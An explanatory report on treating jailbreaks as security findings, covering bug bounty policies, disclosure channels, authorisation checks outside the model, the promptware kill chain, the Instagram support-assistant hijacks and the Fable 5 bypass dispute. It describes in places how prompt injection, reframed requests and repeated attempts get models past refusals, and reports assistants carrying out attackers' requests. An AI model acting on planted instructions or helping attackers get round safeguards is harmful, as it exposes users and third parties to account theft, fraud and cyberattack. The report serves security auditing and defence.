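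If a jailbreak works with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An engineer who tries a jailbreak that works half the time has a 97% chance of seeing it work within five attempts. If it works only once in a hundred attempts on average, the chance of seeing it work within ten attempts is about 10%, and the engineer would need about 300 attempts to reach 95%.

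A programme can deal with randomness in a model's behaviour by setting a minimum success rate for attacks. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts an attack in which someone else's text hijacks a victim's AI agent if it can be reproduced at least 50% of the time. These agents also run on language models, so their behaviour is random too. If a threshold makes agent hijacking manageable, randomness alone can't justify excluding jailbreaks.

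The 50% rule selects reports that staff can check quickly, but it may reject a rare failure that matters a great deal. A patient attacker can also try 300 times, unless the company notices and closes the account.

Duplicate jailbreak reports are also difficult to identify. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, so it has to know when two reports describe the same one. Two prompts with different wording may exploit the same weakness or different ones, and it is hard to tell which by reading them. Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study how to classify the impact of jailbreaks and recognise duplicates. When it launched the new AI programme a year later, it still excluded jailbreaks.

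By then Google was making a different argument, that a reward programme is the wrong format for content problems. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that the feedback button in each product records details staff need for a diagnosis, such as the user's context and the model version. That answers much of the complaint about reproducibility. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the button and found that it gave no acknowledgement and no way to describe a method rather than a particular response. This makes it a poor tool for reporting a technique that produces thousands of bad answers, though it may be the right one for reporting a single bad answer.

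In September 2025, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's authority on computer security, considered how to run programmes for such reports. According to Professional Security, they called the two kinds safeguard bypass bounty programmes and safeguard bypass disclosure programmes. Their advice drew partly on AISI's experience judging a red-teaming contest run by Gray Swan, a security company.

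Their recommendations, as summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, address Google's difficulties fairly directly. A programme should define its scope clearly enough that participants know what counts as success. The company should deal with the weaknesses it already knows about before opening the programme. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing them.

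The two agencies were supportive but warned that sorting and managing the reports could take a lot of work, and that a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They also left open how to judge the severity of a bypass when nobody knows which product will use the model.

Some organisations already do this work. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a contest with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models. 0DIN buys jailbreaks, and presumably wouldn't keep buying them if it couldn't tell a working one from a fake. But it pays at most $1,000 for a jailbreak, compared with $15,000 for extracting a model's learned parameters, which suggests it doesn't value a typical jailbreak very highly. Its price list also doesn't show that developers fix the problems it buys.

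### Answers that the user could find elsewhere

Since 2023 Google has excluded harmful uses of an AI product if other tools make the same use possible, such as asking a harmful question whose answer is already online. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks that produce rude language or information that is "easily findable via search engines".

For many jailbreak reports, a sensible test is how much the answer adds to what the user could already do. An answer that repeats an encyclopedia adds almost nothing. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how people pick locks reveals little danger, however clever it is.

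However, the test applies to individual answers, so a company can't use it to dismiss jailbreaks as a category without checking what they produce. Even if every fact in an answer is public, the help may not be, because a model can combine scattered material, adapt it to the user's situation and explain what went wrong after a failed attempt. The answer in a report may also understate what the technique can do. A careful researcher has good reason to demonstrate a jailbreak on a mild question, but if the jailbreak is universal, someone else can use it on a much more harmful one.

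OpenAI will pay more for a universal biological jailbreak than for most critical flaws in its software, which suggests that it doesn't accept the premise for biology. In July, it doubled its reward for such a jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. In November, it raised its ordinary security bounties too, and Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that a critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT now earns a base reward of up to $30,000. Only exceptional findings can earn a higher base reward, of up to $100,000.

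0DIN also varies its rules by subject. For instance, it doesn't accept jailbreaks of Anthropic's Claude models that concern illicit drugs, and for several other companies' models it excludes copyright violations as well. It gives no reasons, but excluding particular subjects is easier to defend than excluding jailbreaks altogether.

### A defect in somebody else's model

Open WebUI's position is the easiest to sympathise with, because its programmers didn't train the models that its customers connect and can't write a patch that stops every one of those models from producing harmful text. They control the software around the model. They state that a model acting for a user can't exceed that user's permissions, and they treat it as a vulnerability if crafted input gets past an access check or runs code through a flaw in Open WebUI. They don't pursue a report if its only effect is that the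 model produced bad output.

This seems right about who can repair the model. But Google and OpenAI train the models in their own products, so for them the premise is a reason to accept the report.

It is also incomplete for other deployers. Open WebUI lets the organisations that install it add filters, content checks and confirmation prompts. An organisation that adds these has its own safeguards and can adjust them when someone gets past them. The organisation also chose the model and could choose another.

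Most importantly, a premise about who can repair a fault helps determine where a researcher should send the report, but it doesn't imply that nobody should receive it. Piao and colleagues point out that a researcher may not know which company's model an application uses. They recommend that application vendors either run a disclosure programme and forward relevant reports to the model's developer, or state which AI services they depend on and direct researchers to those companies' policies. If a deployer excludes jailbreaks and does neither, the report may not reach anyone who can act on it.

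### Where a report can go

Sending a report to the developer doesn't always work either. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, using the address its bounty rules gave for model issues. He attached redacted evidence that the model had given detailed instructions for a chemical weapon. By Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account, he received only an automated response. This is one person's experience with one company.

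The private programmes have a different drawback. Participants in OpenAI's biological bounty sign a secrecy agreement, which according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". There is a good reason for some secrecy, because a criminal could use a jailbreak that somebody published before the developer had blocked it. But the agreements have no clear end date, and they don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. The developers also judge severity themselves, often by criteria they don't publish, and each has an incentive to decide that a report is minor. (Anthropic has since opened a channel for jailbreaks of one model that requires no secrecy agreement, though it covers only cyber risks.)

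Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers keep only full prompts and harmful outputs secret, publish their grading criteria and accept reports all year. They eventually want an independent clearing house to grade each jailbreak, notify every affected developer at once and allow publication after a limited period. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, had already called for shared reporting infrastructure and better protection for researchers. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, draws the same conclusion from a universal jailbreak that AISI found, calling such findings "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

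*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, July 2026) announced an early version of such a system. FLARE-AI is a free tool that sends one report about an AI flaw to every organisation that needs to see it. At launch it was a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports. One of the recipients is CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* explains that CERT/CC's experts will review the reports, arrange disclosure with the affected companies if warranted, and can issue CVE identifiers. They will still have to decide whether a jailbreak qualifies for a CVE identifier.

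### Public bounties and commissioned audits

People often treat evidence that jailbreaks are unsuitable for a public bounty as if it also showed that they fall outside a commissioned audit, which is a different conclusion. Google has argued only that they are unsuitable for a bounty. In the statement SecurityWeek quotes, it says a reward programme isn't "the right format" for content problems and encourages people to report them by another route.

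An endless supply of jailbreaks could swamp a public bounty, which promises to pay for each valid report, and disputes over duplicates would affect who gets paid. An audit team, by contrast, can record the exact model version and settings, repeat an attempt 300 times if necessary, and group similar prompts into a single finding. It doesn't have to find every jailbreak, just as it doesn't have to find every fault of other kinds. The premises about endless supply and reproducibility therefore give little reason to leave jailbreaks out of audits.

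The other three premises do apply here, but whether they are true depends on the product. The tester has to ask whether the model's output could hurt anyone outside the session, whether it adds to what the user could find anyway, and whether the client can do anything about it. For an internal tool that summarises meeting notes for staff and has no access to anything else, the answer to all three questions may well be no. The client would then pay to learn that its model can be jailbroken, which it could have assumed, so leaving jailbreaks out would be reasonable.

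OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public bounty programme but pays selected researchers to find them in private. OpenAI and Anthropic also work voluntarily with government testers. According to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, these testers look for weaknesses in the developers' systems and help to strengthen the safeguards. A deployer who cites OpenAI's public rules as a reason to leave jailbreaks out of an audit is therefore following only part of OpenAI's practice.

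## When a jailbroken model can reach tools, data or other people

Leaving jailbreaks out of a security audit is much harder to defend when the model can do things its user isn't authorized to do. Persuading a chatbot to swear produces only a rude sentence, but a user who persuades a support assistant to change the email address on someone else's account gains control of that account.

Instagram users lost accounts in this way in the first half of 2026. Meta had let its AI support assistant change an account's email address and reset its password, so that it could help people who had lost access. According to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, attackers asked the assistant to put their own email address on other people's accounts, and it did. Meta said over 20,000 accounts were hacked and stolen, according to Fadilpašić (2026)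 in *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*. Reports conflict on whether two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, protected anyone. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) says the attack worked despite it, while Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, says the victims had not turned it on.

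According to The Decoder, Meta's software should have required confirmation from the old address or a known device before changing the address, but the route open to the assistant lacked this check. The attackers hardly needed a jailbreak, because the assistant mostly did what they asked. A tester who tried a collection of known jailbreaks could easily have missed the fault.

### Suppose the model obeys the user completely

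An auditor can find faults like Meta's by assuming that the model does everything the user asks, then listing what the user could read, change or spend without permission. Each item on the list is a security finding, even if no one has a jailbreak that works today.

To answer the question, the auditor lists every tool, document and credential that the model can use, and crosses out whatever the user could already do through their own account. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) expresses this comparison with a set R of permitted pairs, each consisting of someone who wants access and the resource they may have access to. An agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) can give its user forbidden access to a resource t wherever

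(user, t) ∉ R but (agent, t) ∈ R.

In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, because it needs the database for administrative work. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who doesn't have them. If the agent could open only what the employee is allowed to open, the same request would fail however persuasive the employee was.

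Spending is the easiest part of the question to overlook. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* reports claims by Reddit users that they got past the restrictions on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and used the language model behind it for free. They didn't need to read or change anyone's data to cost Amazon money. A usage limit for each account would cap such a loss. (Some of these stories are false. A source told Fast Company that an internal investigation found no evidence for a similar claim about a McDonald's chatbot.)

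In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's NCSC, technical director David C advises designers to assume that a prompt injection will be as damaging as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. The same reasoning covers jailbreaks, because either attack can leave the attacker in control of what the model does.

The advice has a precedent in the security industry. In 2024, Microsoft told companies to assume that any generative AI model could be jailbroken and to limit the damage a jailbreak could do. It added that a jailbreak should not have a severity rating of its own, because the severity depends on what the jailbreak leads to.

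Models have improved a lot since then, but the assumption is still sensible. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's body for testing AI models. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model. Some models were much harder to hijack than others, so a deployer can reduce the number of successful attacks by choosing carefully, but can't count on preventing them all.

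The test shows the worst case but not how likely it is. A company may decide that the damage would be small enough to accept, but it first has to know what the worst case is.

### A refund limit in the wrong place

Suppose a shop's support assistant can issue refunds through a tool that accepts any amount up to 500 euros. The shop wants an employee to approve anything above 50, so it tells the assistant in the system prompt not to go over that amount. If the assistant did whatever the customer asked, the customer could get a refund of 500 euros, which is 450 more than the shop allows without approval.

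Suppose a jailbreak gets the assistant past its instruction in 1% of independent attempts. An attacker with a script can easily make 300 attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, and the attacker would expect about three successes. A 99% refusal rate therefore does little to protect money from someone who can keep trying.

The shop can fix this without changing the model. It can program the refund service, the ordinary software that executes the assistant's requests, to reject any refund above 50 euros that no employee has approved. The attacker still has a 95% chance of getting the assistant to request 500 euros, but no chance of receiving the money if the check works. The jailbreak then no longer has the security impact that the auditor reported.

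If the service checks only the size of each payment, a jailbroken assistant could issue ten refunds of 50 euros for the same order. The service should therefore also limit the total refunded for each order, confirm that the order belongs to the customer, and return the money only to the original payment method.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, describes the general mistake of treating access to a tool as permission for every use of it. Giving a model a refund tool lets it issue refunds, but doesn't establish that a particular refund, for a given amount and to a given account, is allowed. He examined three popular kits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Agent Toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three let a programmer choose the model's tools, but by default none of them checks the values in each call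 against the company's rules before running it. Programmers who want that check have to add it.

In a simulated shop, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed request to redirect the shop's payouts to an attacker's account. The request stood in for the output of a compromised model, and LangChain carried it out. When he sent the same request through ScopeGate, a checking program he had written, ScopeGate rejected it because the account was not on the shop's approved list.

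ScopeGate also rejected all 48 of his prepared attempts to get around it. An earlier version had accepted one kind, a payment whose amount was the special computer value "not a number", because that value passed a simple comparison with the maximum. An auditor should therefore test the limit itself, including with values that no honest customer would enter. These are one researcher's tests of his own program, so they show that the approach can work but are weaker evidence of how well ScopeGate would resist other attackers.

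### When the attempts are not independent

The 95% figure depends on each attempt having the same 1% chance, regardless of what happened before. The true figure could be lower or higher.

It is lower if some requests almost never work and the attacker keeps repeating one of them. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, treat each request as having its own fixed chance of success, and assume that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Under that assumption, the chance of at least one success in N attempts at a randomly chosen request is

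1 − [Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N)] / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, for example, the average chance is still 1%, but most requests have almost no chance and a few have a good one. The formula then gives about 29% for 300 attempts. An attacker who varies the request will do better than one who repeats the same request 300 times.

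CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a similar pattern in attacks on an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. On average, attacks on five tasks succeeded 57% of the time at the first attempt and 80% of the time within 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, success within 25 would be practically certain. Some tasks were evidently much harder for the attackers than others, even with repeated attempts.

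Attackers can also learn from their failures, which raises the figure. When testers from CAISI and Britain's AISI designed new attacks for this model, the success rate rose from 11% with the best existing attack to 81%. Locking an account after ten suspicious requests would cut the shop's figure from 95% to about 10%, although the attacker may be able to open another.

A tester therefore can't conclude much from one refusal, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports the same for one harmful answer. The measured success rate in that study also depended heavily on how the answers were judged. It fell from 100% under a check that only looked for refusals to 50% under a stricter one. A refund test largely avoids this problem because the shop's records show whether the money moved.

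If the refund service enforces the limit, the auditor doesn't need to know the jailbreak success rate. This is the main practical advantage of putting the limit there, since the rate will change whenever the developer updates the model or someone finds a better jailbreak.

### A jailbreak inside planted text

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads while working for an innocent user. Planting them may be enough if the attacker wants something the model would normally do, such as forwarding a file, but if the model would refuse, the text also has to jailbreak it.

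Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, include the security specialist Bruce Schneier and the researcher Ben Nassi. They divide such attacks into seven stages, though an attacker can skip some of them or combine them:

1. Initial access: the planted text reaches the model.
2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak gets the model past its refusals or instructions.
3. Reconnaissance: the text makes the model look for data and tools it can use.
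4. Persistence: the text stays somewhere the model will read it again.
5. Command and control: the model fetches new instructions from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, applications or people.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets what they wanted, such as data or money.

Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated in March 2024, used five of these stages. It reached an assistant by email, relied on a jailbreak, stayed in the mailbox where the assistant could retrieve it again, and copied itself into outgoing messages to steal data and send spam.

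Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 incidents and studies. They found that none of the three cases from 2023 had four or more attack stages, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. (The total is 22, though the figure in their abstract is "at least twenty-one".) They chose prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, so part of the trend may come from researchers trying more ambitious attacks. We also can't tell from their data how often an attack needs a jailbreak. They list something under privilege escalation for 33 of the 36 cases, but the entries include automatic tool use, which may not involve any refusal.

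An audit that includes prompt injection but excludes jailbreaks can miss attacks that would work. Suppose a tester plants a message that asks an assistant to send out confidential files, and the model refuses. If the audit forbids jailbreaks, the tester has to stop and record a failed attack. A real attacker would add a jailbreak to the message and try again. A client who wants to know whether a stranger's email can cause harm therefore has to let the tester use both techniques.

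The result also depends on which model the client chose. In Mellafe Zuvic's measurements, 12 cheaper models, of the kind companies might use for large volumes of routine work, attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models. Rates varied widely within each group, so a client needs results for its own model.

The Berkman Klein Center's *promptware kill chain* (2026), which summarises an article by Schneier and his co-authors, repeats their advice to assume that planted text will get in and to stop the attack at a later stage. A check on the server can do this, but only if it has the right information. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) works through a case in which it doesn't. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains planted text that requests a payment. The agent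 passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the fact that the user had only authorised reading. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It correctly identifies the caller but cannot detect that a stranger's message prompted the call.

David C recommends a simple rule, taken from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that would have prevented this payment. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who sends an invoice has no right to make payments from the company's account, so an agent reading the invoice shouldn't have one either. The rule makes assistants less useful, because people often want one that can read a message and then act on it.

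### Software flaws and hijacking in one chain

A product can also have faults that look harmless until an attacker combines them. In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two ordinary software security flaws, which they first thought nobody could exploit because of other protections in the product.

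The testers then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, CAISI's term for indirect prompt injection against an agent, and got past those protections. Their attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let a skilled attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites the user had logged into. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

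If one team had tested only the software and another only the model, each might have reported something minor. The software team would have found two flaws with no apparent use, and the model team another example of a model following the wrong instructions. OpenAI doesn't specify what it changed, but correcting software in a day is much more plausible than retraining a model to resist hijacking in that time. As in the refund example, the quickest fix was probably outside the model, even though the attack depended on manipulating it.

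A later case also began with an ordinary web flaw. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* reports that the security company Zenity found that one successful phishing message could make an employee unknowingly launch an agent under an attacker's control. The cause was a form of cross-site request forgery, in which a link makes the victim's browser submit a request the victim never intended. Townsend reports that Zenity disclosed the flaw on 4 June 2026 and that OpenAI had fixed it by 8 June.

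### When the model's judgement is the only control

For the refund assistant, an auditor should report the missing authorisation as the finding and include the jailbreak only as evidence that a customer can reach the fault. "The refund service accepts 500 euros without approval" shows the shop's engineers what to repair, whereas they might respond to "a customer can jailbreak the assistant" by rewriting the prompt.

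However, some decisions depend too much on meaning for a fixed rule to make them. One of CAISI's hijacking tasks was to get an agent to send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet that day. An email assistant has to be able to write to those people, so a list of permitted recipients wouldn't stop the attack. Software can limit the number of messages and block unfamiliar links, but a harmful message may contain no link, and blocking unusual messages could also stop legitimate ones. A person or a model has to judge whether the message is appropriate to send. If only the agent's own model does this, its refusal is the security control, and a jailbreak that defeats it is an audit finding in its own right.

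The refund assistant has a smaller version of the same problem. It still decides whether a complaint deserves a refund below 50 euros, so a jailbreak could get money for a customer who has no complaint. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) discusses a similar support agent. It recommends that ordinary software limit the refunds, but acknowledges that the company must still trust the agent to give them for the right reasons.

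OpenAI also writes that most of the attacks it knows of for extracting secrets from a ChatGPT conversation fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. It gives no figures, and it has an interest in presenting its training as effective. But the statement shows that OpenAI relies on refusals as part of its security, so it would be odd for an auditor to ignore the ways around them.

Asking a person to confirm each action can be a second control. When ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, OpenAI's software may show the user what it would send and ask for approval, or block the transfer. Approval works if the user reads and understands the request. Brodt and colleagues caution that people make mistakes when they confirm, and someone who approves dozens of messages a day will probably stop reading them closely.

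David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool when the remaining risk is too high. A less drastic option is often to limit what the model is allowed to do. An assistant that only drafts messages for its owner to send needs much less resistance to jailbreaks than one that sends them itself.

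## When the safeguard is what keeps a dangerous capability from the public

The shop could remove most of its risk by putting a limit in the refund service, because the money had to pass through software it controlled. But some models could help a user do serious harm with an answer alone. Suppose a model can find unknown flaws in hospital software and write working attacks on them. A user who gets past its refusals can copy an attack and run it from another computer, where neither the developer nor the deployer can check anything.

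A jailbreak is a security problem if the model can do serious harm beyond what available tools allow and the developer may release it because of its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the general rule that leading developers have adopted. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each member has published a framework for setting capability thresholds, testing whether a model has reached them, and adding safeguards if the model could otherwise enable serious harm. A developer that releases a model on this basis relies on those safeguards to prevent that harm.

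The people at risk aren't using the product. The hospital has no account with the developer and has never seen the conversation. Google's point that a jailbreak typically affects the user's own session may be true here, but the hospital is still at risk. Calling the answer a content issue doesn't reduce that risk either, because the danger lies in what someone can do with the text.

The CVE definition's clause on security policy also fits this case better than it fits a chatbot that swears. A developer that gives vetted organisations a function but withholds it from the public has a security policy, and a jailbreak lets a member of the public violate that policy.

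### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied. A jailbreak that completely defeated those safeguards would have given anyone the hacking abilities Anthropic had reserved for its partners.

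Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 within days of its release and found a way past some of its cybersecurity safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

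According to an Anthropic source, officials called the company at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. They cited a national security threat but gave no details. Just after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. US export rules treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order covered some of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

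Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model in wide public use. The legal basis is uncertain because, as Harvard Law Review points out, nobody has settled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreign user's prompt.

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of talks. But a source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the government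 had not previously described the model as a threat.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

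In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary whose bureau administers export controls, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). Much of what outsiders know about the government's technical reasoning comes from officials' remarks to reporters.

### What the bypass obtained

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon researchers' paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when they presented the work as ordinary repair. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the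 repairs.

Moussouris doesn't consider this a bypass. People who defend software need a model that can repair a flaw, explain why the repair matters and test whether it worked. She argues that a developer can't remove this ability without making the model worse at defence.

Anthropic calls it a minor bypass. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, described the results as a small number of simple, already known flaws. The company later tested weaker models on the same material and says that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws.

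The government took a more serious view. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos set. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious.

Amazon's spokesperson has publicly confirmed only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks. Sources told Axios that Amazon's report showed access to parts of the Mythos model that posed a national security threat. However, according to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy also told Bessent that he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models, which is a broader concern than a fault specific to Fable 5.

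On the published evidence, Anthropic has the better case about the outputs in Amazon's report. If several weaker models can produce the same answers, an attacker gains little by getting them from Fable 5. Moussouris's review supports this, although Anthropic chose her as a reviewer. She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, whose order she criticised. More than 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, but by her account the signers had not read the paper, so the letter is weak evidence on the technical question.

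Anthropic's account has two weak points. The first concerns an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to attack a program. On 30 June, Anthropic disclosed something it had not mentioned in its 12 June statement: Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. In a later post on its safeguards, Anthropic wrote that it blocks automatic exploit generation and lists exploit development as a high-risk activity. The safeguards seem to have missed something they were meant to stop, although all eight other models Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. A script that tests a repair may also demonstrate the original flaw, which would make it hard to define what counts as exploit development.

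The second concerns the choice of code. Testing on known and planted flaws lets researchers check the answers, but it may not show the most that a technique can obtain. Weaker models matched Fable 5 on this material, but they might not match it if someone used the same technique on code with much subtler flaws. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, and that is true of the results in the report. The government's case depends on whether it would also be true of harder code, and the published evidence doesn't settle that.

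Semafor reported that people in the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. If true, this would make the matter more serious, but Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had. Nolan reports that, according to Anthropic, the White House never raised Chinese access in its talks with the company.

### The safety margin around a classifier

Anthropic's main argument for calling the bypass minor is that it unlocked something the classifiers block only as a precaution. Anthropic divides requests about cybersecurity into four categories:

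- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power station.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing exploits or breaking into a system as a hired tester would.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding flaws that other models can already find.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging or managing software updates.

For Fable 5, Anthropic intends to block the first two categories of request. A classifier can't sort requests perfectly, so Anthropic also makes it block many from the third category and some from the fourth, and calls these extra blocks the safety margin. A request that the classifier rates as slightly suspicious is probably harmless, but blocking it reduces the chance that a harmful request gets through.

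Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and that with a small margin the classifier blocks 95 of them along with 1% of the harmless requests, or about 10,000. With a larger margin, it blocks 99 of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, or about 50,000. The larger margin stops four more harmful requests but also blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on how much damage one harmful answer could do.

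Anthropic set a much larger margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak by how far they get:

- A **minor** jailbreak gets an answer from inside the safety margin that is very unlikely to be harmful.
- A **narrow harmful** jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour.
- A **universal** jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

With a wide margin, many successful jailbreaks will be minor, and knowing this helps the developer decide how urgently to respond. However, the developer also decides where the margin ends, so it could describe an embarrassing failure as minor by classifying the behaviour as low-risk. The published categories help because an outsider can compare a result with them, as with the exploit demonstration.

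Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but it didn't claim that the model was immune to jailbreaks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that, according to Fable 5's model card, Britain's AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges and extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

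Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time. That figure covers only one technique, and a persistent attacker may still get through at that rate, as in the refund example. Anthropic replies that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic is also the source for the report that CAISI's researchers consider both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

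The burden falls on ordinary programmers. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and the company sends blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris writes that she had warned about this. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so they have to defend their software with whatever help Fable 5 provides. She gives no figures for how much this slows defenders, and Anthropic's announcement includes none for the increase in false alarms. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can judge whether the change did more good than harm. A test of such a safeguard should therefore measure how many harmless requests it blocks as well as how many harmful ones it lets through.

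### Four criteria for scoring a jailbreak

During the dispute, the government and Anthropic had no shared scale for comparing their judgements. Smaller disagreements of this kind are common. Gleave says that developers listen to FAR.AI's jailbreak reports but contest how severe the jailbreaks are and decide alone when to update the safeguards.

Anthropic has proposed scoring a jailbreak on four criteria, in a draft it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

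1. **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
2. **Breadth:** how many distinct harmful tasks the same technique works for.
3. **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
4. **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn or find the technique.

The first two scores measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause harm. Under Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, an assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. An assessor may not lower the final level but may raise it, for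 example if a narrow technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

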